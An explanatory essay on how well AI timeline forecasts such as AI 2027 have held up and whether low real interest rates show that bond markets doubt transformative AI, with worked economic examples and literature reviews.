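- **Valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had companies reaching that value in June.
- **Faster AI research:** Progress was well behind the scenario, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of where things stood at the start.

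The last of these scored 17%. One of the scenario's authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the low figure mostly reflects a revised estimate of how much AI was already helping, not of how fast that help was growing. When the group wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published its trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project now thinks the speedup in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

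Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and overestimated how much AI would speed up research. Moving every forecast date earlier or later can't correct both errors, because customers may pay for a tool long before it makes research much faster.

The 65% figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of the authors' best guess. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail, but each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true.

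The group used the grade to adjust its dates. The scenario's year of rapid change starts 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would start after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. The group also expects growth in compute and research staff to slow, which moves its estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, later raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Without the allowance for slower growth, that range would put the start of the year of rapid change between March and October 2027. The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Its forecast dates moved later during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work about a year and a half earlier. Such revisions are reasonable when evidence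 changes, but they show how much a forecast date can depend on a few months of data.

### Why accurate score forecasts don't validate an AGI date

A correct forecast of benchmark scores supports extending the trend by a year or so, but it is no evidence of which point on the trend corresponds to AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can be well calibrated on short, precise questions about benchmarks but poor at forecasting human-level general intelligence. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of discussion.

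Every predicted date for AGI that has passed has been wrong under the more demanding definitions. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's prediction as mostly false and Taelin's as false. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from forecasts that had already failed.

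When AGI fails to arrive by an early predicted date, that is only weak evidence about which later date is right. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 5%. The chance of five years passing without AGI is 44% for the first (0.85^5) and 77% for the second (0.95^5). Five years without AGI would therefore favour the second forecast by less than two to one.

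Resolved questions about benchmarks also provide less information than the same number of independent questions, because one strong new model can raise many scores at once. If *n* forecasts have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, they provide as much information about the average error as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasts. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The measurements have a similar problem, because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit came from METR's time horizon programme. He calculates that the 71 results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented sources.

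Trends can also break, and a short backtest may not include a break. Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50% in a single step. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that predate "reasoning" systems, which do much more computation while answering, and warned that progress could therefore be faster than they predicted. Their forecasts of dates are far less certain than their forecasts of scores. They expected AI agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

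One wrong assumption can make a long-range forecast inaccurate. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra projected when developers could afford the computation she thought AGI would require, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and hardware prices, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would improve 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. The model would have looked reliable to anyone who checked only its spending forecasts.

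Sarma and colleagues point out that chip companies used Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less self-fulfilling. That may make it weaker evidence that technological trends can last for decades. Published AI trends could also become self-fulfilling if companies invest to keep up with them. A forecast that comes true this way is still accurate, but its success is weaker evidence that the method would work once companies stop aiming for the trend.

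Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, along with independent tests of influential models. However, some milestones may be hard to check. In a typical run of the *AI 2027* timelines model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. That is far longer than any of METR's current tasks, so METR couldn't use them to confirm the prediction even if it came true.

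## Why would the prospect of AGI raise interest rates?

Investors who buy a 30-year bond are also making a forecast, since the bond's value depends on what the next 30 years will be like. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI soon would drive real interest rates up sharply, whether they thought it would make people rich or wipe out humanity. Because long-term real rates were low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in the next 30 to 50 years or bonds were severely mispriced.

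They expanded the post into a paper that November. A June 2026 version keeps the central argument, according to a summary in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026).

### The reason to save

People save partly because they may need money more later than they do now. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct in ten years has no reason to save for that date. Both want to spend more now and lend less. But society as a whole can't spend next decade's income today, so the interest rate rises until people are willing to wait.

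The mathematics starts from a single loan. Someone who lends one unit of consumption this year gives up satisfaction worth *u*′(*C*₀), where *C*₀ is this year's consumption and *u*′ is marginal utility, the value of consuming a little more. Next year they get back 1 + *r* units, each worth *u*′(*C*₁). They discount this benefit by a factor *β*, because they are impatient, and by *s*, the probability that they survive to enjoy it. If the benefit were greater than the cost, people would lend more and the interest rate would fall. It settles where cost and benefit are equal:

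1 = *βs* E[*u*′(*C*₁)/*u*′(*C*₀)] (1 + *r*),

where E means the expected value. Economists call this the Euler equation. Chow and colleagues write *δ* instead of *s* and introduce it as the probability of death, but the equation is correct only if it is the probability of survival, which is how they go on to use it.

To get a simpler formula, suppose that people know consumption will grow at a rate *g*, and that *u*′(*C*) = *C*^(−1/*σ*). The ratio of marginal utilities is then *e*^(−*g*/*σ*). Writing *βs* as *e*^(−*ρ*) and 1 + *r* as *e*^*r*, and taking logarithms, gives the Ramsey rule:

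*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

Here *ρ* combines impatience and the risk of extinction, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. In the post, Chow and colleagues use *σ* for the reciprocal of this measure and write the last term as *σg*. In the paper, they use a *ρ* of 1% and a *σ* of 1, which means that doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% annual risk of extinction would add about 5 points to *ρ* and so to the interest rate. The real rates in their data had never gone above 5%.

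Economists usually put *σ* between 0.2 and 2. With growth of 30%, the real interest rate would be 16% if *σ* is 2 and 151% if it is 0.2, so any value in the range gives a rate that is extraordinary by historical standards. The lower value is hard to reconcile with this simple rule, because it implies a real rate of 6% even when growth is only 1%.

How suddenly AI progress happens doesn't matter much for this argument. The interest people demand on a bond that pays out in 2050 depends on how rich they expect to be then, whether growth speeds up gradually or all at once.

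Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate. If consumption growth follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with variance Var, the rule becomes

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ* − Var/(2*σ*²).

The last term arises because money matters most when people turn out poorer than expected. A safe bond pays the same in bad times as in good ones, so it works as a kind of insurance, and people accept a lower yield on it. Suppose news about AI raises expected growth from 1% to 3%, but also raises its standard deviation from 2 percentage points to 20. With *σ* equal to 1, the higher growth adds 2 points to the interest rate and the extra uncertainty subtracts 2. The rate stays at about 2%, even though investors' expectations have changed considerably.

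### From a probability to a yield

Few investors would be certain about transformative AI, so it is more useful to ask what a given probability would do to a bond. Suppose that growth is 1% a year for 15 years. There is then a probability *p* that it jumps to 30%, and otherwise it stays at 1%. With a *ρ* of 1% and a *σ* of 1, a bond that makes a single payment of one unit in year 30 has a price today of

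*P* = *e*^(−0.3) [(1 − *p*)*e*^(−0.3) + *pe*^(−4.65)],

and its yield is −ln(*P*)/30. The factor outside the brackets is 30 years of impatience at 1%. The terms inside reflect how rich people will be. Consumption grows by a factor of *e*^0.3, or 1.35, if nothing unusual happens, and by *e*^4.65, or about 105, if growth takes off. The last column of the table replaces the growth explosion with extinction at some point before year 30.

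| Probability | 30-year real yield, growth explosion | 30-year real yield, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| 25% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 75% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 16.5% | no buyer at any price |

The two kinds of AI future have almost the same effect because the bond is nearly useless in both. An extra dollar is worth about 1% of what it is worth today to someone who has become 105 times richer. A 10% chance that the bond will be nearly useless takes about 10% off its price, which adds only a third of a percentage point to the annual yield over 30 years. The choice of *σ* hardly matters for the same reason. A 10% chance of a growth explosion adds 0.31 points to the yield with a *σ* of 2, and 0.35 points with a *σ* of 0.2.

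With a 10% chance of the explosion, average growth over the 30 years is 2.45%. Putting that average into the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 3.45%, which overstates the rise by a factor of about four. The formula with the variance term gives 0.6%, which is too low, because it assumes that growth follows a bell curve and this example has two widely separated outcomes.

An imminent growth explosion should be much easier to detect in bond yields than a distant one. For a ten-year bond, a 10% chance that growth jumps after five years raises the yield from 2.0% to 2.8%, and a 50% chance raises it to 6.8%. This fits the claim by Chow and colleagues that markets were firmly rejecting the shortest timelines, of ten years or less.

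At the end of 2022, the 10-year and 30-year real yields in the United States were both 1.6%. The example gives 2.0% when there is no chance of transformative AI, so a yield of 1.6% would imply a negative probability. The example's baseline must therefore be at least 0.4 points too high, an error larger than the 0.35 points that a 10% chance of transformative AI would add. The 1.6% yield is still strong evidence that investors didn't think a growth explosion was as likely as not, but it is almost no help in telling whether they gave it a 10% chance or none.

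An investor can also expect AGI with some confidence and still be near the top of the table. For example, they might think AGI is 50% likely by the late 2030s, but give it only a 20% chance of producing 30% growth, because adoption could be slow or some jobs could still need people. Their probability of a growth explosion is then 10%. Low yields would be much harder to reconcile with a belief that AGI is both close and almost certain to transform the economy or end it.

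Chow and colleagues point out that anyone who holds those stronger beliefs should see a chance to profit. If yields on the bond in the example rose from 1.6% to 4.3%, its price would fall by more than half, and investors who had bet against it would make a lot of money. The post's order-of-magnitude estimate of the potential gain is $1 trillion or more in the US Treasury market alone. People who trust their own short timelines could also borrow cheaply now and repay later, for instance to fund AI safety research. Chow and colleagues treat the market's view as one model among several, so they don't ask readers to discard views based on technical grounds.

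### Do growth expectations move real rates?

Theory could be wrong about how people save, but Chow and colleagues found some support for it in four countries, where higher real yields came before faster growth. They also used this correlation to infer future growth from yields. The American 10-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied average growth of 2.6% over the next decade, and Britain's yield of −0.2% implied 0.7%. They warn that this inference takes the correlation far too seriously, but both growth figures are far below 30%.

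A correlation between the levels of growth and real rates can mislead. Population growth has slowed and populations have aged, which could have lowered both without either causing the other. Chow and colleagues therefore also looked at whether real rates change when growth forecasts change. They used forecasts of growth over the next ten years from Consensus Economics, whose 89-country surveys supplied their inflation forecasts.

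They made the comparison for both inflation-linked bonds and ordinary bonds adjusted for expected inflation. A government that might not repay has to offer a higher yield, so they also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against default. The table shows how many percentage points higher the real rate was, on average, when expected growth was one point higher.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth |
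|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change since last survey | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels, because errors in estimated default risk matter less when they stay the same over time. The coefficients for changes average 0.53. In the Ramsey rule this number is 1/*σ*, so *σ* would be about 1.9, near the top of the usual range.

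The results support the direction of the effect better than its size. Changes in expected growth explain at most 10% of the variation in the changes in real rates. To limit the influence of outliers, Chow and colleagues also excluded cases where expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though they report that the signs stay the same if those cases are included. A jump in growth from 1% to 30% is 58 times larger than the biggest change they kept. If the average coefficient still held, such a jump would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points, but there is no data on how people save when they expect to be a hundred times richer.

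The regressions also can't prove that growth expectations cause the change in rates. A recession, for example, might lower growth forecasts and lead investors to buy safe bonds for unrelated reasons. Chow and colleagues planned to address this with announcements of new patents, which should change growth expectations for reasons largely unrelated to the bond market. They stated in the 2023 draft's abstract that growth expectations cause higher rates, but the section with the patent test was unfinished. Andrews and Farboodi describe the evidence in the 2026 version as a correlation across countries.

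Other researchers have found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi list five such studies, published between 2013 and 2024, and note that the studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of inflation, or both.

Chow and colleagues argue that both choices can hide the effect. Over a year or two, higher interest rates can accompany slower growth, because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy. Many studies also estimate expected inflation from past inflation, which works badly when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected inflation of only 2.7%. Using the past figure would make the real interest rate look a full percentage point too low, an error almost three times the effect of a 10% chance of transformative AI in the example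 above. Default risk also distorts very long histories of real rates. One archival series shows real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt that governments would repay them.

These are good reasons to prefer long-term, inflation-linked bonds, but the record of such bonds is short, so researchers who want more data have to accept worse measurements. In the post, Chow and colleagues sought a longer record by comparing up to 70 years of ordinary bond yields from 39 countries with growth that was not adjusted for inflation. The relationship was again positive, but they considered this much weaker evidence, since inflation alone could produce it.

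### Do people save less when they expect to die?

There is less evidence that extinction risk raises real rates, because nobody has a record of how that risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of individuals whose own life expectancy changed. A new AIDS treatment reached some parts of Malawi before others, and people whose life expectancy rose saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had underestimated how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers gave them accurate information. In the United States, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

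These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect a shorter future. They can't show how the bond market would respond, because one person's saving doesn't affect the interest rate. The comparison with extinction is also imperfect. A dying parent may keep saving for their children, but extinction would remove that motive. On the other hand, a diagnosis gives someone a specific reason to change their plans, and a vague risk shared by everyone might not have the same effect.

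The Cold War would be a closer comparison, but the evidence is confusing. In their post, Chow and colleagues mention studies in which people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less. In their paper, they describe a 1990 survey of 431 Americans as finding the opposite, though that description may be a mistake. They also report that countries where people perceived more risk tended to have lower national saving in the 1980s.

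Nuclear war is also more survivable than extinction, so the risk of it can affect interest rates differently. People who expect to survive a disaster but be poorer afterwards have a reason to save more, which lowers real rates. If investors worry that AI could cause a survivable catastrophe, they may find safe bonds more attractive.

### Why have real yields risen since 2020?

The yields that Chow and colleagues quoted at the end of 2022 were much higher than earlier that year. In March 2022, the 30-year real yield was below zero and the 10-year real yield was below −1%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power over 50 years.

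Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report average daily changes in American real rates that imply the 10-year TIPS yield rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points between the start of 2020 and September 2025. They focus more on the natural rate of interest, *r*\*, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They use four statistical models of bond prices to estimate it as the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. All four estimates reached a low in 2020 or 2021 and then rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points.

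The models are necessary because expected interest rates are only one part of a TIPS yield. Investors usually want extra return, called a term premium, for tying up their money for years. They may also want a liquidity premium, because TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds. If either premium rises, so does the yield, even if nobody has changed their mind about growth. All four models remove the term premium, and two also remove the liquidity premium.

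AI doesn't explain the timing of the rise in *r*\* very well. Most of the rise took place between 2021 and 2023, and it started well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It is also small compared with what the Ramsey rule predicts for explosive growth. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. The economics writer Matthew Klein notes that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, and that they started that boom well above recent levels.

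Government deficits are a common explanation for the rise. A government that borrows more competes with other borrowers for savings, which pushes yields up. Between 2020 and 2025, official projections of US federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a survey of earlier research in which a lasting increase in the deficit of 1% of GDP raises long-term real yields by 1 to 6 basis points. An older study found an increase of about 25 basis points. If the deficit grew by 3% of GDP, real yields would rise by 3 to 18 basis points according to the survey and by 75 according to the older study. These estimates differ by more than the 35 basis points that a 10% chance of transformative AI would add.

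To measure how much deficits had affected *r*\* since 2020, Christensen and Rudebusch picked 52 dates with news about them, such as elections and official cost estimates of new laws. They added up the changes in *r*\* from the day before each date to the day after. These changes account for about a fifth of the rise in *r*\* from its low point. By the same method, *r*\* fell slightly around major AI model releases and also around Federal Reserve meetings. More than the entire rise therefore happened on other days, which Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle. Possible causes they suggest include less open global capital markets, the after-effects of post-pandemic inflation, and investment in clean energy. Investors may also learn about AI and deficits gradually, from company results or everyday use, in which case short windows would miss much of the effect.

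Monetary policy can move long-term yields even if it has no lasting effect on the natural rate. The 30-year real yield rose by more than 1.6 percentage points between March and December 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to bring inflation down. That rise is over four times the effect of a 10% chance of transformative AI.

AI can also raise real rates through the demand for capital. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete for savings, as governments do, and can push rates up even if their lenders don't expect AGI. Andrews and Farboodi point out that good news about productivity should have this effect in standard models of investment, because it makes new equipment more profitable. Concurrent concern about public borrowing makes the causes of higher rates harder to separate. In *Progress and peril* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements warns about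 weakening government finances and questions whether the AI investment boom can last.

Central bankers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in February 2026 that AI would increase demand for capital and that households might save less if they expected higher wages, which is the consumption smoothing that Chow and colleagues describe. Barr had already raised his estimate of *r*\* modestly because of higher productivity. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* lists higher spending by people whose wealth has grown and rising prices linked to AI as further upward pressures. It says AI might lower inflation but finds no clear sign of this yet.

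Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to cut costs so much that the central bank can keep interest rates lower without overheating the economy. If the Fed acts on that view, short-term real rates could stay low for some time even if investors come to expect faster growth. In some economic models, even long-term rates fall on good news about AI, for example because most of the gains go to people who save a large share of their wealth.

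## Could interest rates stay low even if investors expected AGI?

Low real interest rates are evidence against AGI only if investors who expected it would push rates up. Those investors might not, either because the prospect of AGI wouldn't make people save less, or because investors who foresaw it couldn't profit from knowing.

The 30-year US real yield was 2.75% on 31 March 2026. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but still within historical norms and far below what he would expect if investors were confident of 30% growth.

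### When other people get the gains

The Ramsey rule, which links interest rates to growth, treats the whole economy as one household. In 2026 Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, published a model in which households differ. In that model, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract as given in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*.

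In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI shifts wealth towards households that own risky assets, such as shares. Other households own few of these assets, so they miss the gains, and their wages may fall as AI takes over their work. They expect to have less to spend later, so they try to save more and put their savings into safe bonds. If these households set the price of safe bonds, the yield falls even while the economy grows quickly.

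The two groups can require very different interest rates to lend. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that shareholders consume 40 of every 100 units this year and bondholders consume 60. Next year total consumption rises by 11%, but bondholders' consumption falls by 1%. Shareholders' consumption must then rise from 40 to 51.6, or by 29%. Under the Ramsey rule, with 1% impatience and a *σ* of 1, bondholders would lend at a real rate of about zero, while shareholders would want about 30%.

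Shareholders in this position should want to borrow from bondholders at close to zero, which would push the rate back up, so the rate can stay low only if something limits their borrowing. Lenders cap how much they lend against shares, and a shareholder who borrows heavily could lose everything in a crash. In Maresca's model, the extra annual return on shares over safe bonds grows from 6 percentage points to more than 20. A premium that large makes sense only if shareholders can't borrow much more or are afraid to.

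Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in their 2023 post. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so a small elite's wish to spend its future riches early would largely determine the interest rate. This effect depends on how easily the elite can borrow. Chow and colleagues also argued that growth above 30% would be impossible without benefits throughout the economy. Maresca's 11% is far below that, but Halperin disagrees with Maresca about the effect on rates and said in the interview that even 10% growth would certainly push them up a lot.

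Bonds can become more attractive even to workers who expect AI to raise their incomes on average. Suppose a worker sees an 80% chance that AI will raise her income by 30% and a 20% chance that it will halve it. On average, her income rises by 14%. But if the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her income, so that it doubles when her income is halved, its expected future value is 0.8/1.3 + 0.2/0.5, or 1.015 times its value today. She therefore has slightly more reason to save than if her income were certain to stay the same.

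*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) also models investors who fear losing out. They can't buy the privately owned AI capital that may displace their consumption, so they buy shares in listed AI companies as insurance. Andrews and Farboodi note that the fear of disaster in this model could also raise bond prices, which would lower yields. AI wrote all of Chen's paper except the preface, so it is best read as a sketch of a possible mechanism.

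None of these arguments helps explain low rates if investors expect extinction. Neither shareholders nor bondholders would have any reason to save, and the insurance would be worthless because nobody would survive to collect it.

### A race to own AI

Maresca had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In the model of Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI replaces all human workers when it arrives, and the economy then grows by 30% a year. Each household's share of the AI labour is proportional to

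(*k*/*K*)^*λ*,

where *k* is the household's capital at that moment, *K* is the average household's capital, and *λ* measures how much wealth matters. If *λ* is 0, every household gets the same share. If *λ* is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

Capital therefore gives its owner the ordinary return plus a claim on future AI labour, while bonds pay only interest. Households will lend only if the interest makes up for the claim they give up by not buying capital, so the interest rate rises above the return on capital. Each household saves more to get ahead of the others, but none of them succeeds because they are identical. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

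The table gives real interest rates in the model's first year. Maresca fitted the chances of AI arriving each year to forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and by Metaculus users.

| Importance of wealth (*λ*) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
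| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

The model's interest rates with a race are hard to take literally because households start by saving about 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca himself calls extreme. He suggests that borrowing limits, or households with different beliefs, would give more realistic results.

If nobody expected transformative AI, the model's interest rate would be 2.8%. In the row without a race, expecting it raises the one-year rate by less than 0.3 points but at least doubles the 30-year rate. The actual 30-year yield of 2.75% is therefore much lower than one would expect if ordinary savers shared these forecasts and thought they would share in the gains.

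Much of the difference between Maresca's two models seems to come from what people do when they fear being left behind. They can buy safe bonds as protection, which lowers yields, or sell them to buy shares in AI companies, which raises yields, and in practice they probably do both.

### More savings and safer government debt

Interest rates could also fall because the people who gain most from AI save most of what they gain. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend all their wages and capitalists save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. In the model, AI does work that people used to do, so income moves from workers to capitalists. Total saving rises, and investors have to accept a lower return.

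The interest rate stays high early in the boom, because companies need money for investment and consumption is still catching up. It drops sharply later, once the capitalists have become much richer. The yield on a 30-year bond could reflect the drop long before it happened, because it depends roughly on the average short-term rate expected over the bond's life. If investors expected real rates of 4% for five years and then 1% for 25, the 30-year yield would be about 1.5%, ignoring any extra return for risk.

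Workers need not lose in this model, unlike in Maresca's 2026 model. Caballero says in a revised abstract that their wages end up higher if the boom succeeds. But success depends on investors staying optimistic for long enough, and a loss of confidence can send the economy back to where it started. Growth also doesn't explode permanently, since it stops when the stock of capital reaches its new level. The model is therefore a better argument that rates could stay low during a large AI boom than that they could stay low with 30% growth.

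Companies might also reduce the demand for savings. Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier research in which good news about future productivity leads firms to postpone investments they couldn't easily reverse. A company that expects much better AI next year may not want to rebuild its business around this year's. Current spending on data centres suggests that such delays haven't been the main effect so far.

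A different explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth raises tax revenue, while much government spending depends on other things, such as how many people turn 65. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, use rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, which makes official US budget projections. Under these rules, if slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents.

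They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the roughly $32 trillion in US government debt. If investors fully priced this in, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points. Elsewhere in the same post, they put the fall at 101 basis points, 39 of which come from lower expected inflation and so would not directly affect real yields.

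This explanation works only for modest growth. Safer debt can lower the yield only by removing the compensation for risk already in it, which is probably small when the real yield is below 3%. In Kung and Paron's own calculation, real rates rise about one for one with growth in the long run. If growth rose by 28 percentage points, the resulting rise in rates would far exceed any reduction from safer debt.

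Bondholders may not benefit even from modest growth. Kung and Paron note that Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve that also finds AI would help public finances less than its advocates suggest. Income from capital is often taxed less than wages, so the shift from wages to capital that drives Caballero's result would reduce the fiscal benefit of growth.

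Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fall around AI model releases, a finding that prompted several of these explanations. They saw little change in the price of insurance against a US default on the same dates. That counts against the fiscal explanation, though not decisively, because default insurance doesn't cover losses from inflation.

### What will a dollar buy?

The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. That is reasonable if growth means more of the same goods, but growth also brings new and better ones. Nicholas Decker, a writer quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, gives the example of television. If televisions get much better but stay the same price, a dollar spent on one will bring more enjoyment later than it does now, so people have a reason to wait to spend it. Andrews and Farboodi cite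 work by Philip Trammell and others on economies with a growing variety of goods, where real yields can stay flat or decline as expected growth rises.

A small change to the Ramsey rule captures the idea. Take *σ* to be 1, as in the earlier examples. If new goods make an extra dollar more valuable at a rate of *v* a year, the real interest rate becomes

*r* = *ρ* + *g* − *v*.

With *ρ* at 1% and growth of 10%, the ordinary rule gives an interest rate of 11%. If *v* is 9%, the rate is only 2%. New goods would cancel most of the effect of growth only if they raised the value of a dollar almost as fast as people's spending grew. That is a demanding condition, but nobody can measure *v* for products that don't exist yet.

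Medicine is probably the best case for the argument. A 50-year-old who expects an expensive treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has a good reason to save. But if growth has made her a hundred times richer by then, she could pay for the treatment without having saved. New goods keep interest rates low only if they are expensive compared with people's future incomes. Halperin hopes AI will bring biomedical progress and many new consumer goods, the kind of growth that would weaken his indicator.

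People may also judge their consumption against what others have. Suppose they care only about how far their consumption exceeds a level everyone regards as normal. Today they consume 100 and the normal level is 50. In 20 years they consume 200, but the normal level has risen to 150. They are still 50 above it, so an extra dollar matters as much as before, and the real rate only has to compensate them for their impatience.

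Andrews and Farboodi report that Chow and colleagues discuss some models of this type in an appendix to the 2026 version of their paper, along with models of shortsighted consumers, who don't adjust their saving to distant prospects. It seems plausible that people's standards would keep up with a doubling of consumption, but less plausible that people who consumed 10,500 would feel no better off than they do today at 100. As with unequal gains, neither new goods nor rising standards would give anyone a reason to save for a future after extinction.

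### Can anyone profit from expecting AGI?

Even if the theory is right that rates would rise if everyone expected AGI, they could stay low if only a minority did. One critic of the 2023 post pointed out that rates rise either because very many people save less or because well-informed investors bet on a rise, and argued that neither is likely to happen in time.

A minority of investors can't move interest rates much by saving less. The critic estimated that the world's balance sheets total at least $500 trillion and that tens of millions of people would have to change their saving to move rates. If a few thousand technologists convinced that AGI was coming spent everything they own, the effect on the bond market would be too small to notice.

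Bets have a different problem, which is that the payout comes too late to matter. A contract that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives is worth nothing to its owner, who by then is either dead or so rich that $100 is trivial. Nobody would therefore buy it the day before, and knowing that, nobody would buy it the day before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so nobody would buy it today, even if every trader is certain that AI is coming.

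The bet on rising real rates that Chow and colleagues proposed pays off as soon as other people start to expect AGI and bond prices fall, which can happen before AGI arrives. If prices fall in 2029 and AGI arrives in 2035, the investor has six years to spend the profit.

The critic replied that such an investor is betting on other people's beliefs, and that those people may realize what is coming too late. Investors often depend on each other's beliefs, but doubters usually have to accept the evidence eventually, such as when a company's profits appear. The objection is therefore strongest if AGI arrives suddenly, without an earlier acceleration in growth to persuade doubters. If growth picks up for several years first, there is time for yields to rise and early investors to profit.

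They also have to survive until then. Take a bond that makes one inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years and yields 2.75%. An investor borrows the bond, sells it for $100 and plans to buy it back for less. After three years, ignoring interest on the $100, the result depends on the yield:

| Change in yield after three years | Cost of buying the bond back | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up 2 points | $63 | $37 profit |
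| No change | $109 | $9 loss |
| Down 1 point | $142 | $42 loss |

An investor who bets against a bond by borrowing and selling it loses money if nothing happens, because the bond gains value as its payment date approaches. A recession that pushed people into safe assets could cause a larger loss, even if the investor was right about AGI. The bond's lender would demand more cash as the price rose, and an investor who couldn't provide it would have to close the bet while the price was high.

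Professional fund managers also risk losing their clients. A manager may have to report losses year after year while waiting for other investors to take AGI seriously. If the clients leave in the fourth year and yields jump in the sixth, the manager gets nothing for having been right, so matching other funds is much safer for a manager's career.

These limits also restrict the size of the bets. A fund with $10 billion that sold $50 billion in bonds would be betting against less than 0.2% of US government debt. Halperin noted in the interview that people in San Francisco are betting tens of billions of dollars on rapid AI progress, but even that is small compared with a $32 trillion market. Many of them also prefer AI shares because they expect higher returns than from betting on interest rates.

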